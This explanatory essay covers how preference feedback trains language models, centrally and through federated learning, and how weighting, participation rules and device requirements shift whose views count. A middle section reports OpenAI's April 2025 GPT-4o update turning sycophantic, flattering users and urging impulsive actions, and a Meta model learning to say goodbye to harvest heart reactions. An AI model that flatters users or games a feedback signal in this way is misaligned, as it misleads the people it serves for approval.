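# Whose preferences count when language models learn from decentralized feedback

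## How a model learns from feedback that stays on users' devices

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then tunes it towards answers that people like, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and training makes the kind they pick more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a system's goal from pairwise preferences instead of having an engineer write a numerical reward by hand. The comparisons normally sit in one database under the developer's control. In federated learning, each participant, or client, instead keeps its own comparisons on a phone or a company server and trains a copy of the model there. It sends back only the changed model, and a central server combines what the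 clients return.

Learning from feedback that stays on users' devices is attractive for its privacy and reach. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned an early instruction-following model using judgments from about 40 contractors. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Feedback from millions of phones would represent a broader group, but training would still need a rule for how much each person counts. Part of that rule is implicit in the loss function and in the conditions under which a phone may connect.

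### From a choice between two answers to a training signal

Suppose a prompt x has two possible answers, A and B. The usual starting assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score r and the chance that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Nobody can observe the scores, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. Its loss on one comparison is

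−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss for a comparison is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher. Training lowers the average loss across comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons.

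The formula does not include who made each choice. This matters for a contested pair, where different groups of people rank two answers in opposite orders. If a share q of the comparisons favours A, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0.41 for q = 0.6. A population in which 60% firmly want A and 40% firmly want B therefore produces the same scores as one in which everyone picks A six times in ten. Collecting more labels per pair would help a developer tell these populations apart, but to limit costs, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons in its data.

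The language model then trains against the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual goal as

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the same model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The best possible π has an exact form:

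π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the expression for A by the expression for B shows what becomes of the contested pair: the model's odds of giving A over B are the original odds times (q / (1 − q)) to the power 1/β. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, a 60–40 split among people comes out as 60–40 in the model's answers. With β at 0.1 it comes out as roughly 98–2. Actual training stops short of this optimum and carries lessons over from other prompts, so the numbers show a direction more than a forecast. Even so, the minority (here, simply the people on the less common side of a contested pair) can lose nearly everything while the system counts every comparison correctly.

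Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same optimum by a shorter road. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact form around, so that the score of an answer becomes β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

−log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

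Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the strongest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The method needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training, which are much of its appeal for training on users' devices. Skipping the reward model doesn't change the outcome for the minority, because the optimum is still the one that turned a 60–40 split into 98–2.

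### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard federated algorithm at Google: federated averaging, or FedAvg. It works in rounds. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, applied it to preferences with 200 simulated clients, each holding a slice of a public dataset of Reddit answers. One of their rounds goes like this:

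1. The server draws 10 of the 200 clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each of the 10 trains its copy for 30 steps on its own comparisons.
3. Each sends the changed copy back and keeps the comparisons.
4. The server takes a weighted average of the 10 copies, and the result is the model that opens the next round.

They ran 500 such rounds to train a selector, which picks the better of two answers and so did the job of a reward model. DPO fits the same four steps. In *OpenFedLLM*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the DPO loss in step 2 to train a language model of 7 billion parameters with five simulated clients, two of them active in each round. To limit the data sent, they froze the model's original 6.7 billion parameters and trained only 4.2 million added ones, so each client sent about 0.06% of the model's size.

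Taken together, the rounds are an attempt to minimize one quantity:

F(φ) = Σ p_m F_m(φ), with Σ p_m = 1

φ stands for the parameters of the model, F_m for the average loss on client m's own comparisons, and p_m for that client's weight.

### The weights decide whose loss matters

In the original algorithm, p_m is the client's share of all training examples. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that this choice makes F the same objective as training on everyone's pooled data. Leaving the data on devices therefore does not, by itself, shift influence from one person to another. If every client takes part, federated training gives each comparison equal weight, as centralized training usually does, so people who supply more comparisons have more influence.

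Weighting clients by their number of examples can give a very different result from weighting them equally. Suppose 20 heavy users have made 100 comparisons each and 80 light users have made 5 each. The heavy users hold 83% of the weight under example-count weights (2,000 of 2,400 comparisons), but only 20% under equal weights. If the heavy users prefer A on some contested pair and the light users prefer B, example-count weights train the model towards A and equal weights train it towards B. Ouyang and colleagues partly limited this effect in their centralized system by capping each user at 200 prompts, but the users supplied only the prompts and contractors did the judging.

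In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) questioned why a model should be trained to fit clients' pooled data. They imagine a system that can reach many owners of expensive phones, 70% of whom are technical people, but few owners of cheaper phones, 5% of whom are technical people. A model that fits the pooled data fits the first group, although most of the world's phones belong to the second. They also proved, with a two-client example, that such a model can perform worse for its worst-served client than a model built to protect that client, by a fixed margin that more data cannot remove.

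Equal weighting also has problems. A person with two phones counts twice, and if the clients are organisations, one with a thousand members counts the same as one with ten. A client with only three comparisons sends back a very noisy update, which gets as much weight as one based on far more data. Even so, equal weighting may not reduce overall quality much. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 clients, the largest with between 3 and 17 times the data of the smallest. It found that equal weights raised accuracy about as much as an elaborate method for removing conflict between the clients' updates, which gained 0.78 percentage points. However, the simulation used image classifiers, and images have correct labels in a sense that pairs of responses people disagree about do not. Weighting by data size is still "the main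 reference point" for new methods, according to *FedOUI* (2026).

### Missing a round is different from losing weight

Only some of the clients take part in any one round, but drawing them uniformly doesn't reduce a small group's average weight. Take the 200 clients again, give them equal weights, and suppose that 10 of them share a minority view. If the server draws 10 clients per round, the chance that it draws none of the group is (190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191), or about 59%. In the other 41% of rounds, the group holds on average 12% of the weight, more than twice its share of the population. Over the long run, its average weight is exactly 5%, which matches that share.

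*Clustered Sampling* (Fraboni, Vidal and colleagues, 2021) focuses on this distinction. A sampling scheme can represent every client properly in expectation and still fail to do so in a given round because of variance. In the example, the group's share of a round has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points around its mean of 5%, but the standard deviation of its average share over 500 rounds is only 0.3 points. This variance makes the model shift towards the clients sampled most recently and take longer to converge. Fraboni and colleagues reduce it by drawing each of the round's clients from a different pool, which raises every client's chance of appearing without changing anyone's average weight.

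Bias arises when the inclusion probability, the chance that a given client's update enters a given round, differs between kinds of client. If the 10 minority clients are available half as often as the rest, their average share falls from 5% to about 2.6%, and running more rounds makes the model converge on the wrong share. In effect, the system gives each client a weight proportional to p_m times its inclusion probability. This distorts the model's preferences only if the users whose clients take part less often also want different answers. Users who connect intermittently but want the same answers as everyone else lose little except speed.

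Proofs that FedAvg works with partial participation tend to assume that the server chooses devices at random. In *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that it still converges to the best solution of the weighted objective, for a well-behaved class of losses that does not include those of neural networks. Their proof requires the server to draw clients at random, with known probabilities. In the practical procedure they describe, the server uses the first K devices to respond and ignores the rest, known as stragglers. Those K devices are a random sample only if response speed is unrelated to who owns the device. McMahan and colleagues had already doubted that, noting that speakers of American and British English probably plug in their phones at different times, but they left the problem outside the scope of their experiments.

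The arithmetic of step 4 can tilt the weights too. The *Field Guide* version divides by the total weight of the clients present. With two clients holding 90 and 10 comparisons and one drawn per round, whichever comes up gets the whole round, so over time they count half each instead of 90–10. The error here favours the small client. (Fraboni and colleagues also call the original FedAvg sampling "biased", but in their formula the current model stands in for absent clients, which shortens every client's step by the same factor and favours nobody.)

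### Three arrangements under one word

Researchers use "decentralized" for systems that differ greatly in what the server receives. In the loosest sense, only the people are spread out. They volunteer their opinions, and the developer pools these in one place. Wu and colleagues cite the example of OASST, an open project that gathered preference data from a large number of real users. A developer who holds such a pool can count how often each person appears and reweight the data accordingly.

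In federated learning proper, devices send the server model updates but not the users' comparisons. On large phone networks, the server may not be able to tell whose update it has received. According to the *Field Guide*, designers usually assume that devices have no identifier and may take part only once during training. This privacy makes people willing to join, but it also makes it hard to check who is missing.

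In a third design, each client is an organisation or a demographic group that rates candidate answers by its own standards and sends the scores to a server, which merges them into one reward. Disagreement between groups is visible in the scores, but disagreement within a group is lost before the scores reach the server.

### Five points where a view can lose weight

Between someone's opinion and the answers a model finally gives, there are five places where that opinion can shrink or disappear.

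1. Volunteering. People who press a feedback button, such as the thumbs in ChatGPT, may want different things from people who never do.
2. Enrolment. Some devices can never qualify for training, and the *Field Guide* leaves open whether they even belong to the population. The resulting distortion is enrolment bias. A missing client leaves no update to scale up, so any correction has to lean on enrolled people who resemble the absent ones; FedIPW is a method of this kind.
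3. Timely participation. An enrolled phone may be offline or slow, and production systems may discard updates that arrive after a time limit. If this happens more to some clients than to others, the result is participation bias. Asynchronous training tries to reduce it by accepting late updates.
4. Combination. The aggregation rule, the formula that turns many clients' contributions into one training signal, may be an average, as in FedDPO and FedRLHF, or a vote, as in FedBiscuit. MaxMin-RLHF and APPA instead pay special attention to the groups that the model serves badly.
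5. Use of the final model. A shared model can be best overall and still worse for a particular client than one of its own. When Ye and colleagues trained one model across four simulated clients with different specialities, it ranked first on average but scored 0.805 on a finance test where the finance client's own model scored 0.834. Personalization, which adapts the shared model with a client's own data, may close such gaps, and FedGD concerns how far the shared starting point helps or hinders it.

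Losses at the first three points multiply. Suppose 20% of users hold a minority view, and that compared with other users they are half as likely to volunteer, 70% as likely to own a qualifying phone and 80% as likely to finish a round. Together, these gaps make them only 28% as likely to contribute, and their share of the training signal drops from 20% to about 6.5%. An aggregation rule that protects the worst-served group applies only after these losses, and it can protect only groups whose devices have sent updates.

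## Feedback buttons in ChatGPT and the April 2025 update

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and OpenAI trains its models partly on those ratings. Rating is optional, so the feedback comes only from users who choose to give it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, using a new training signal based on these ratings. Four days after the rollout started, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI pooled the ratings centrally, so the episode is evidence about self-selected feedback, not about faults in federated training.

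### How the thumbs entered the reward

OpenAI explained the mechanism in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how the model used its memory of a user, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

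A small example shows how this can happen without the older signals getting any worse. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 0.3 points on the older signals, while the flattering answer wins by 1 point on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs carry weight w and the older signals 1 − w, the flattering answer comes out ahead once w passes 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not give the real weights.)

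OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of feedback used in training, and a model that has learned to earn good ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Before a launch, the company gives the new model to a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response.

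The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that there were problems with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

That diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called its more detailed version an "early assessment", and neither account includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal. The accounts also don't separate two possible biases. People who click may want different things from people who don't, or almost anyone may reward flattery in the moment and regret it later. The second bias would remain even if every user rated every answer. The episode is therefore good evidence that volunteered feedback can mislead a developer,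 but much weaker evidence that one group of users outweighed another.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction. It planned an opt-in trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback before a launch, which would again rely on volunteers. The company conceded that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. It was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" but did not explain how it would choose the people who give it.

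### Who presses the button

Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a response rate or any information about who clicks. Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from the company's chatbot, Meta AI, receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add by holding a finger on the message. The hearts cluster in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. The paper breaks the reactions down by topic but not by type of user.

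They trained a reward model on a million examples from the chatbot's production traffic, again pooled centrally. A message with a heart counted as 1 and a message without one as 0. Silence therefore counts against an answer, even when the user liked it and simply never presses hearts. If s_g is group g's share of the messages, l_g(a) the share of that group who like answer a, and c_g the chance that they press the heart when they like something, then

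P(heart for a) = Σ s_g · c_g · l_g(a)

Suppose 60% of messages come from people who like only answer A and press the heart on 0.05% of the answers they like. The other 40% come from people who like only B and press it 0.2% of the time. A then gets hearts on 0.03% of messages and B on 0.08%, so B wins although most people prefer A. Self-selection gives less weight to people who rarely click, and they may well be the majority. It hurts a minority only if its members are also less inclined to click. When clicks are this rare, a small absolute difference in click rates is enough to reverse the result.

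Han and colleagues then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, giving the heart signal a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.3 weight raised hearts by 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages, while the helpfulness reward fell by 16%. The model also learned to say goodbye more often, because goodbyes attract hearts. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it kept saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People who use the chatbot for other things get the same bubblier personality, shaped by reactions from conversations unlike their own.

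### What recruited panels add

A developer that pays a panel of raters can see who is missing from it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific at £9 an hour. Each participant filled in a survey about themselves, then held up to six conversations with a selection of 21 language models and scored the answers. The British and American samples roughly match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, but the whole panel still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

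Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators were paid $28 to $90 an hour, but the first wave of recruits missed Meta's demographic targets badly enough that it ran a second wave for the underrepresented groups. Meta then selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The recruitment firm screened for some proficiency in English because the instructions were in English, so the panel excludes people who speak none.

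| Feedback | Who takes part | Amount | Published detail about the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT thumbs (OpenAI) | Users who choose to click | Not in OpenAI's accounts | None in OpenAI's accounts |
| Meta AI hearts (Han and colleagues) | Users who choose to react | About 0.1% of messages | Conversation topics only |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | Paid crowdworkers born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, location and more |
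| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | Paid annotators in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics |

These details let researchers measure how much the choice of people matters. In PRISM, older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Preferences also differed by region. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than in the overall ranking of 21 models, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Kirk and colleagues also compared their ranking with one from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on models' answers, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with the paid panel. This comes close to directly comparing volunteers with recruits,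 but the Arena's visitors also ask more about coding and other practical tasks, so the difference in people can't be the only explanation for the gap.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose a model. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, selected the model those people rated highest, and measured how well it suited everyone else. When all 100 were white, the average result for the whole sample was better than with a representative 100, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white group. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when participants compared it with up to three others.

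Balancing a panel by country doesn't guarantee a range of opinion. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues had the polling firm YouGov ask 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, to choose between answers to everyday prompts that expressed different values. The answers varied in whether they leaned towards religion and tradition or secular reasoning, and in whether they stressed security or self-expression. People disagreed widely within each country, and nationality explained little of the variation. The English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of the human preferences.

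This creates a problem for any kind of feedback, paid or volunteered, because people can only choose among the answers they see. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that leaned traditional. Asking the model to write four answers together that reflected "diverse values" raised this to 60%. Most training methods they tried could barely steer a model towards traditional values using the ordinary sets, but did much better using the varied ones. A thumbs button gives users less choice than either kind of set, since they see one answer and can only approve or reject it.

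### Whether reward models favour some groups

If some groups supply most of the feedback, reward models should agree with those groups more often. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took pairs of answers that PRISM participants had scored, checked whether each model ranked the pair the same way as the participant, and averaged the agreement within each demographic group. They measured unfairness as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

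The gap between the two most extreme groups was 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion, 3.5 to 8.4 for ethnicity, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender, depending on the model. The religion figures are the largest and the least reliable, because PRISM's conversations include only three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions, and groups that small often land at the extremes by chance. The location result is more reliable because every region compared had at least 43 people and the difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine models.

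In a second test, Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then had a reward model score the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.3, compared with −7.1 for a Muslim and −7.2 for a Buddhist. The reward model scored a language model's impression of each group, which may be a caricature. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle also found that reward models were poorly aligned with several demographic groups, and that the order of the groups was consistent across models.

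Li and colleagues suspect that people in richer regions use chatbots more and so contribute more preference data, which would be self-selection at a global scale. They couldn't test this because developers rarely document who gave the feedback. A consistent order across models could also come from the text used to pretrain the underlying language models.

Their proposed repair, FaRM, takes pairs of answers written in the voices of different groups that a reward model scores very differently, and retrains it to minimize

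(1 − λ) · average of [r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)]² + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term pushes the two scores together. The second keeps the model's parameters θ near their original values θ₀, and λ sets the balance. Without the second term, a model that gave every answer the same score would be a perfect solution. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model, FaRM cut the average gap between groups from 5.5 to 3.1 points. It also lowered the model's score on difficult chat comparisons from 84.9 to 73.9 and on safety from 92.7 to 87.5. Li and colleagues describe the overall loss in performance as a slight compromise, which seems to understate an 11-point drop. They also chose the best λ using the test data, so a fresh test might show a smaller benefit.

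FaRM moves a reward model towards indifference between the groups' answers. This may stop a minority from losing every contested pair, but it doesn't teach the model what that minority wants. For that, the model needs feedback from members of the minority, and Li and colleagues list federated collection among the ways to get a more balanced supply. Federated collection might draw in people who won't send their conversations to a company, if they own a qualifying device. But FaRM also needs answers labelled by group, and a server that can't identify who sent an update doesn't have those labels.

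## Training on phones: which devices are allowed in and which are cut off

Companies have trained models on people's phones since the late 2010s, often to improve keyboards. Google uses federated learning for Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Meta built a system called Papaya that trained a next-word predictor across a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Learning how people type is very different from learning which answers they prefer. But the engineers of these systems published figures on which phones took part, and a developer tuning a chatbot on phone users' preferences would face the same problems with batteries, Wi-Fi and slow processors.

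### What a phone needs before it can join

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described Google's system after more than a year of production use. A phone could train only while it was idle, charging and connected to an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, and training stopped if any of these conditions lapsed. The phone also needed a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. The first three rules protect the owner, since training uses battery power and could run up a data bill. They also keep people out, because in some countries, as the engineers acknowledged, most people rarely have access to an unmetered network.

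Meta's *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used the same three conditions and gave each phone a limit of four minutes to finish its training. *FLINT* (2023) describes a menu from which LinkedIn engineers could pick their own criteria. One example required Wi-Fi, a battery at 80% or more and a recent operating system, and only some users qualified. The menu also included account age and reputation, so engineers could exclude new users regardless of which phone they owned.

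Some of these rules cause enrolment bias and others cause participation bias, but the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a person who has no Wi-Fi at home or at work may never meet a Wi-Fi requirement that excludes other people only temporarily.

The memory rule would exclude many more phones if the model were a chatbot. Gboard's next-word model had about 1.4 million parameters in 2019, while the model that Ye and colleagues tuned with simulated clients has 7 billion. The larger model takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 3.5 GB if compressed to four bits, and training needs extra memory on top of that. Freezing most of the parameters reduces what a client has to send, but the phone must still hold all of them.

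Even phones that pass every hardware test are often unavailable. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) uses data from real phones, most of which were charging and on Wi-Fi less than 40% of the time. Availability peaks at night. In a mostly American population, Bonawitz and colleagues saw four times as many phones taking part at the busiest hour as at the quietest. Phones also dropped out more often during the day, when their owners were more likely to pick them up.

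### 130 invitations for 100 places

If the server waits for every phone it has selected, the round lasts until the slowest one finishes. Huba and colleagues found that training times on Meta's phones varied by a factor of more than 100. With 1,000 phones per round, the average round took 21 times as long as the average phone needed.

Google dealt with this through over-selection, inviting more phones than the round needed and keeping the first to finish. Between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out of a typical round, so the server usually invited 130% of its target. The surplus covered the drop-outs and allowed the server to discard some stragglers. Papaya used the same 30% surplus when it trained in rounds.

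Suppose the server needs 100 reports and invites 130 phones, of which 26 are slow and always finish last. The 104 fast phones supply all 100 reports. The slow phones received 20% of the invitations but have no influence, even though the server chose the 130 phones at random.

Drop-outs soften the result a little. If the server needs K reports and invites N phones, a share s of them are slow and a share d of all phones drop out regardless of speed, then

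places left for slow phones = K − N(1 − s)(1 − d), or zero if that is negative

With 8% dropping out, about 96 fast phones finish and the slow group gets the other 4 places. The size of the slow group matters more than the dropout rate. If 40% of the invited phones are slow and nobody drops out, the group gets 22 places and loses almost half of its influence. A group that always finishes last and makes up less than 23% of the invitations can lose all of its places. This is the extreme case, since real phones don't finish in a fixed order, but it shows why the rule hurts small groups most.

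Bonawitz and colleagues published the outcomes of about 1.5 million training sessions. In 75% of them, the phone finished and the server accepted its update. In 22%, the phone finished too late and the server rejected the update, and in 2% something interrupted the training. Over-selection accounts for nearly all of the 22%. When 130 phones compete for 100 places, 23% of them cannot get a place, however fast they are. The harm depends on whether the same phones lose every time, which these totals can't show.

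### How many phones get through

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's older training system for Gboard with its replacement. The older system trained a Japanese language model over 38 days. During that time, 35.5 million phones met the conditions at least once, but only 8.5 million, or 24%, contributed. Another 20.5 million never received work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it.

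Limited capacity explains much of this shortfall. Training ran for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, which makes 19.5 million places. Even if no phone had taken part twice, training could have reached only 55% of the available phones. In practice, the phones that contributed did so 2.3 times on average, and most phones never took part.

Phones were more likely to take part in training if they were available more often or at times when few others were. Participation bias therefore doesn't always work against people with unusual schedules. Someone who works nights and charges a phone at midday may face less competition for a place and end up with more influence than a typical user.

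*Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) found a similar concentration in a simulation based on smartphone data. The most active 30% of devices did 81% of the computation when the simulation included realistic differences between phones, compared with 54% when it ignored them. On average, a device in the top group therefore did about ten times as much as one outside it, instead of less than three times as much. The state of the phone mattered more than its hardware, because devices that people use constantly are less often idle and so check in less. Heavy phone users with expensive handsets may therefore lose influence, as well as people with cheap ones.

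With Google's replacement system, phones no longer have to race each other. Each phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them once. Training happens later on secure server hardware that can decrypt the data only for programs published in advance. This stretches the usual meaning of federated learning because the data leaves the phone, although Google designed the system so that its own staff can't read it. For a Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them, with no bias towards phones that were available more often. Few phones failed partway, because preparing an upload takes far less work than training. The phone's memory also matters much less, which could make the design more practical for large models. So far, Google has used it only for models of up to 10 million parameters.

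The phone must still be charging, connected to Wi-Fi and have enough battery. It must also upload before training starts, because the system can't add later uploads. People who connect every few weeks no longer have to compete within each round, but they do have to meet this single deadline. A phone that first connected on the tenth day would have had some chance of a turn under the older system but none in this run. Google could collect for longer, but the decryption keys expire. With keys that last 30 days, each extra day of collection leaves one less day for training.

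### Whether the missing phones hold different data

Losing some phones would do little harm if their data looked like everyone else's. Huba and colleagues tested this on real phones by training the same small language model with and without over-selection, using one million phone updates for each version. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between when predicting the next one, so lower is better.

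| Training in rounds | Perplexity, all clients | Perplexity, clients at the 99th percentile for amount of data | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for every phone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 |
| With over-selection | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 |

Over-selection made training seven times faster but made the model worse for everyone, and people with the most data lost by far the most. The slowest phones often had the most text to train on, so the server was discarding updates from heavy typists. In a preference system, the equivalent would be people who had compared hundreds of answers. Weighting updates by example count gives these people extra influence, but a deadline can take it away.

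Huba and colleagues reasonably treat this as unfairness to slow clients, but the table can also be read more mildly. With over-selection, the model served heavy typists about as well as the average user, though it had fit them much better when their updates counted. Still, only the engineers waiting for the result benefited from this loss. Meta's remedy was asynchronous training, which accepts late updates.

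Huba and colleagues use the version that waits for every phone to represent the whole population, but even that version includes only phones that met the entry rules. The experiment therefore measures the effect of cutting off slow phones after they join, not of excluding phones that could never join.

The closest evidence of a link between the kind of phone and the kind of data it produces comes from people's movements. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues, 2026) studied two weeks of network records from 53,253 phones in a European capital. It sorted 178 phone models into three tiers by age, price and processor speed. A typical low-tier phone was about four years old and a quarter as fast as a typical high-tier one. Owners of better phones travelled more widely and visited a greater variety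 of places. Across phone models, the rank correlation between capability and variety of movement was 0.76.

That number makes the link look stronger than it is for individuals, because it compares the median owner of each model. The study's fitted curves imply that a randomly chosen owner of a high-tier phone has more varied movements than a randomly chosen owner of a low-tier phone only about 58% of the time. The link with poverty is even weaker: low-tier phones were somewhat more common in deprived neighbourhoods, but the distributions of deprivation for any two tiers never differed by more than 5 percentage points. The study may understate both links because it left out the most intermittent users, keeping only phones that were active on at least 10 of the 14 days. It also covered only the capital, where 22% of phones were low-tier, compared with 41% in a separate 2022 catalogue for the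 whole country.

Zanella and colleagues then simulated federated training with a small neural network that predicts where a person will go next. Balancing the tiers across three groups of clients improved their measure of fairness by up to 34% without reducing accuracy. They also cite earlier evidence from federated recommendation systems that excluding low-tier devices can make a model significantly less fair. There is a good case that phones differ in what a model can learn from their data, although how much they differ depends heavily on the task.

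### Are the rules themselves unfair?

Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers on the subject and argue that this kind of exclusion results from developers' choices. A large model shuts out older phones. Deadlines favour people with fast connections, as do selection methods designed to collect as many updates as possible per round. Over time, the model fits the faster clients better. Calling the others "stragglers" makes their absence sound like a mere technical problem, so Taik and colleagues want developers to ask at the selection stage whether their rules are exclusionary.

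They also criticize how researchers test for unfairness. Most of the papers split a standard dataset into artificial clients that differ in their data but have equal computing power and equally good connections, so a method can do well without being tested on clients that are too slow to take part. Fewer than 10% of the papers used data from the field they were stated to help.

I find no measurement in that argument of harm in a deployed system, but none is needed to show that developers are making a choice.

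The charging and network rules can be defended as protecting the people they exclude. Dropping the Wi-Fi requirement would let in more people who pay for data by the megabyte, but they would be charged for taking part. This defence doesn't apply to over-selection, which saves the developer time but doesn't benefit the owner of a slow phone.

Bonawitz and colleagues report that Google checked for bias by testing each trained model on live users before adopting it. They had not seen uneven participation cause a problem, but said this probably depended on the application and the population. These tests can easily miss harm to a small group if they measure only averages. If a new model is 1% better for 95% of users and 10% worse for the other 5%, the average still improves by about 0.45%.

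### From typing to values

None of these deployments measured opinions, so nobody can tell from them whether people with slow or rarely connected phones prefer different answers. The strength of any such link matters as much as the number of phones excluded from training.

Suppose 20% of users hold a minority view, and over-selection removes every update from the slowest 20% of phones. If the view is equally common among owners of slow and fast phones, its share of the training signal stays at 20%. If 30% of slow-phone owners and 17.5% of other users hold it, its share falls to 17.5%. It disappears only if everyone who holds the view has a slow phone. If the correlation between slow phones and the view is as weak as the correlations between phones and neighbourhoods in the European study, excluding every slow phone would shift the balance only slightly.

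Differences between countries could produce a stronger correlation between network access and preferences, since access to unmetered networks varies by country and Kirk and colleagues' panel showed some regional differences in preferences. But Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within countries, so a global system that required Wi-Fi might still include people on both sides of most contested pairs.

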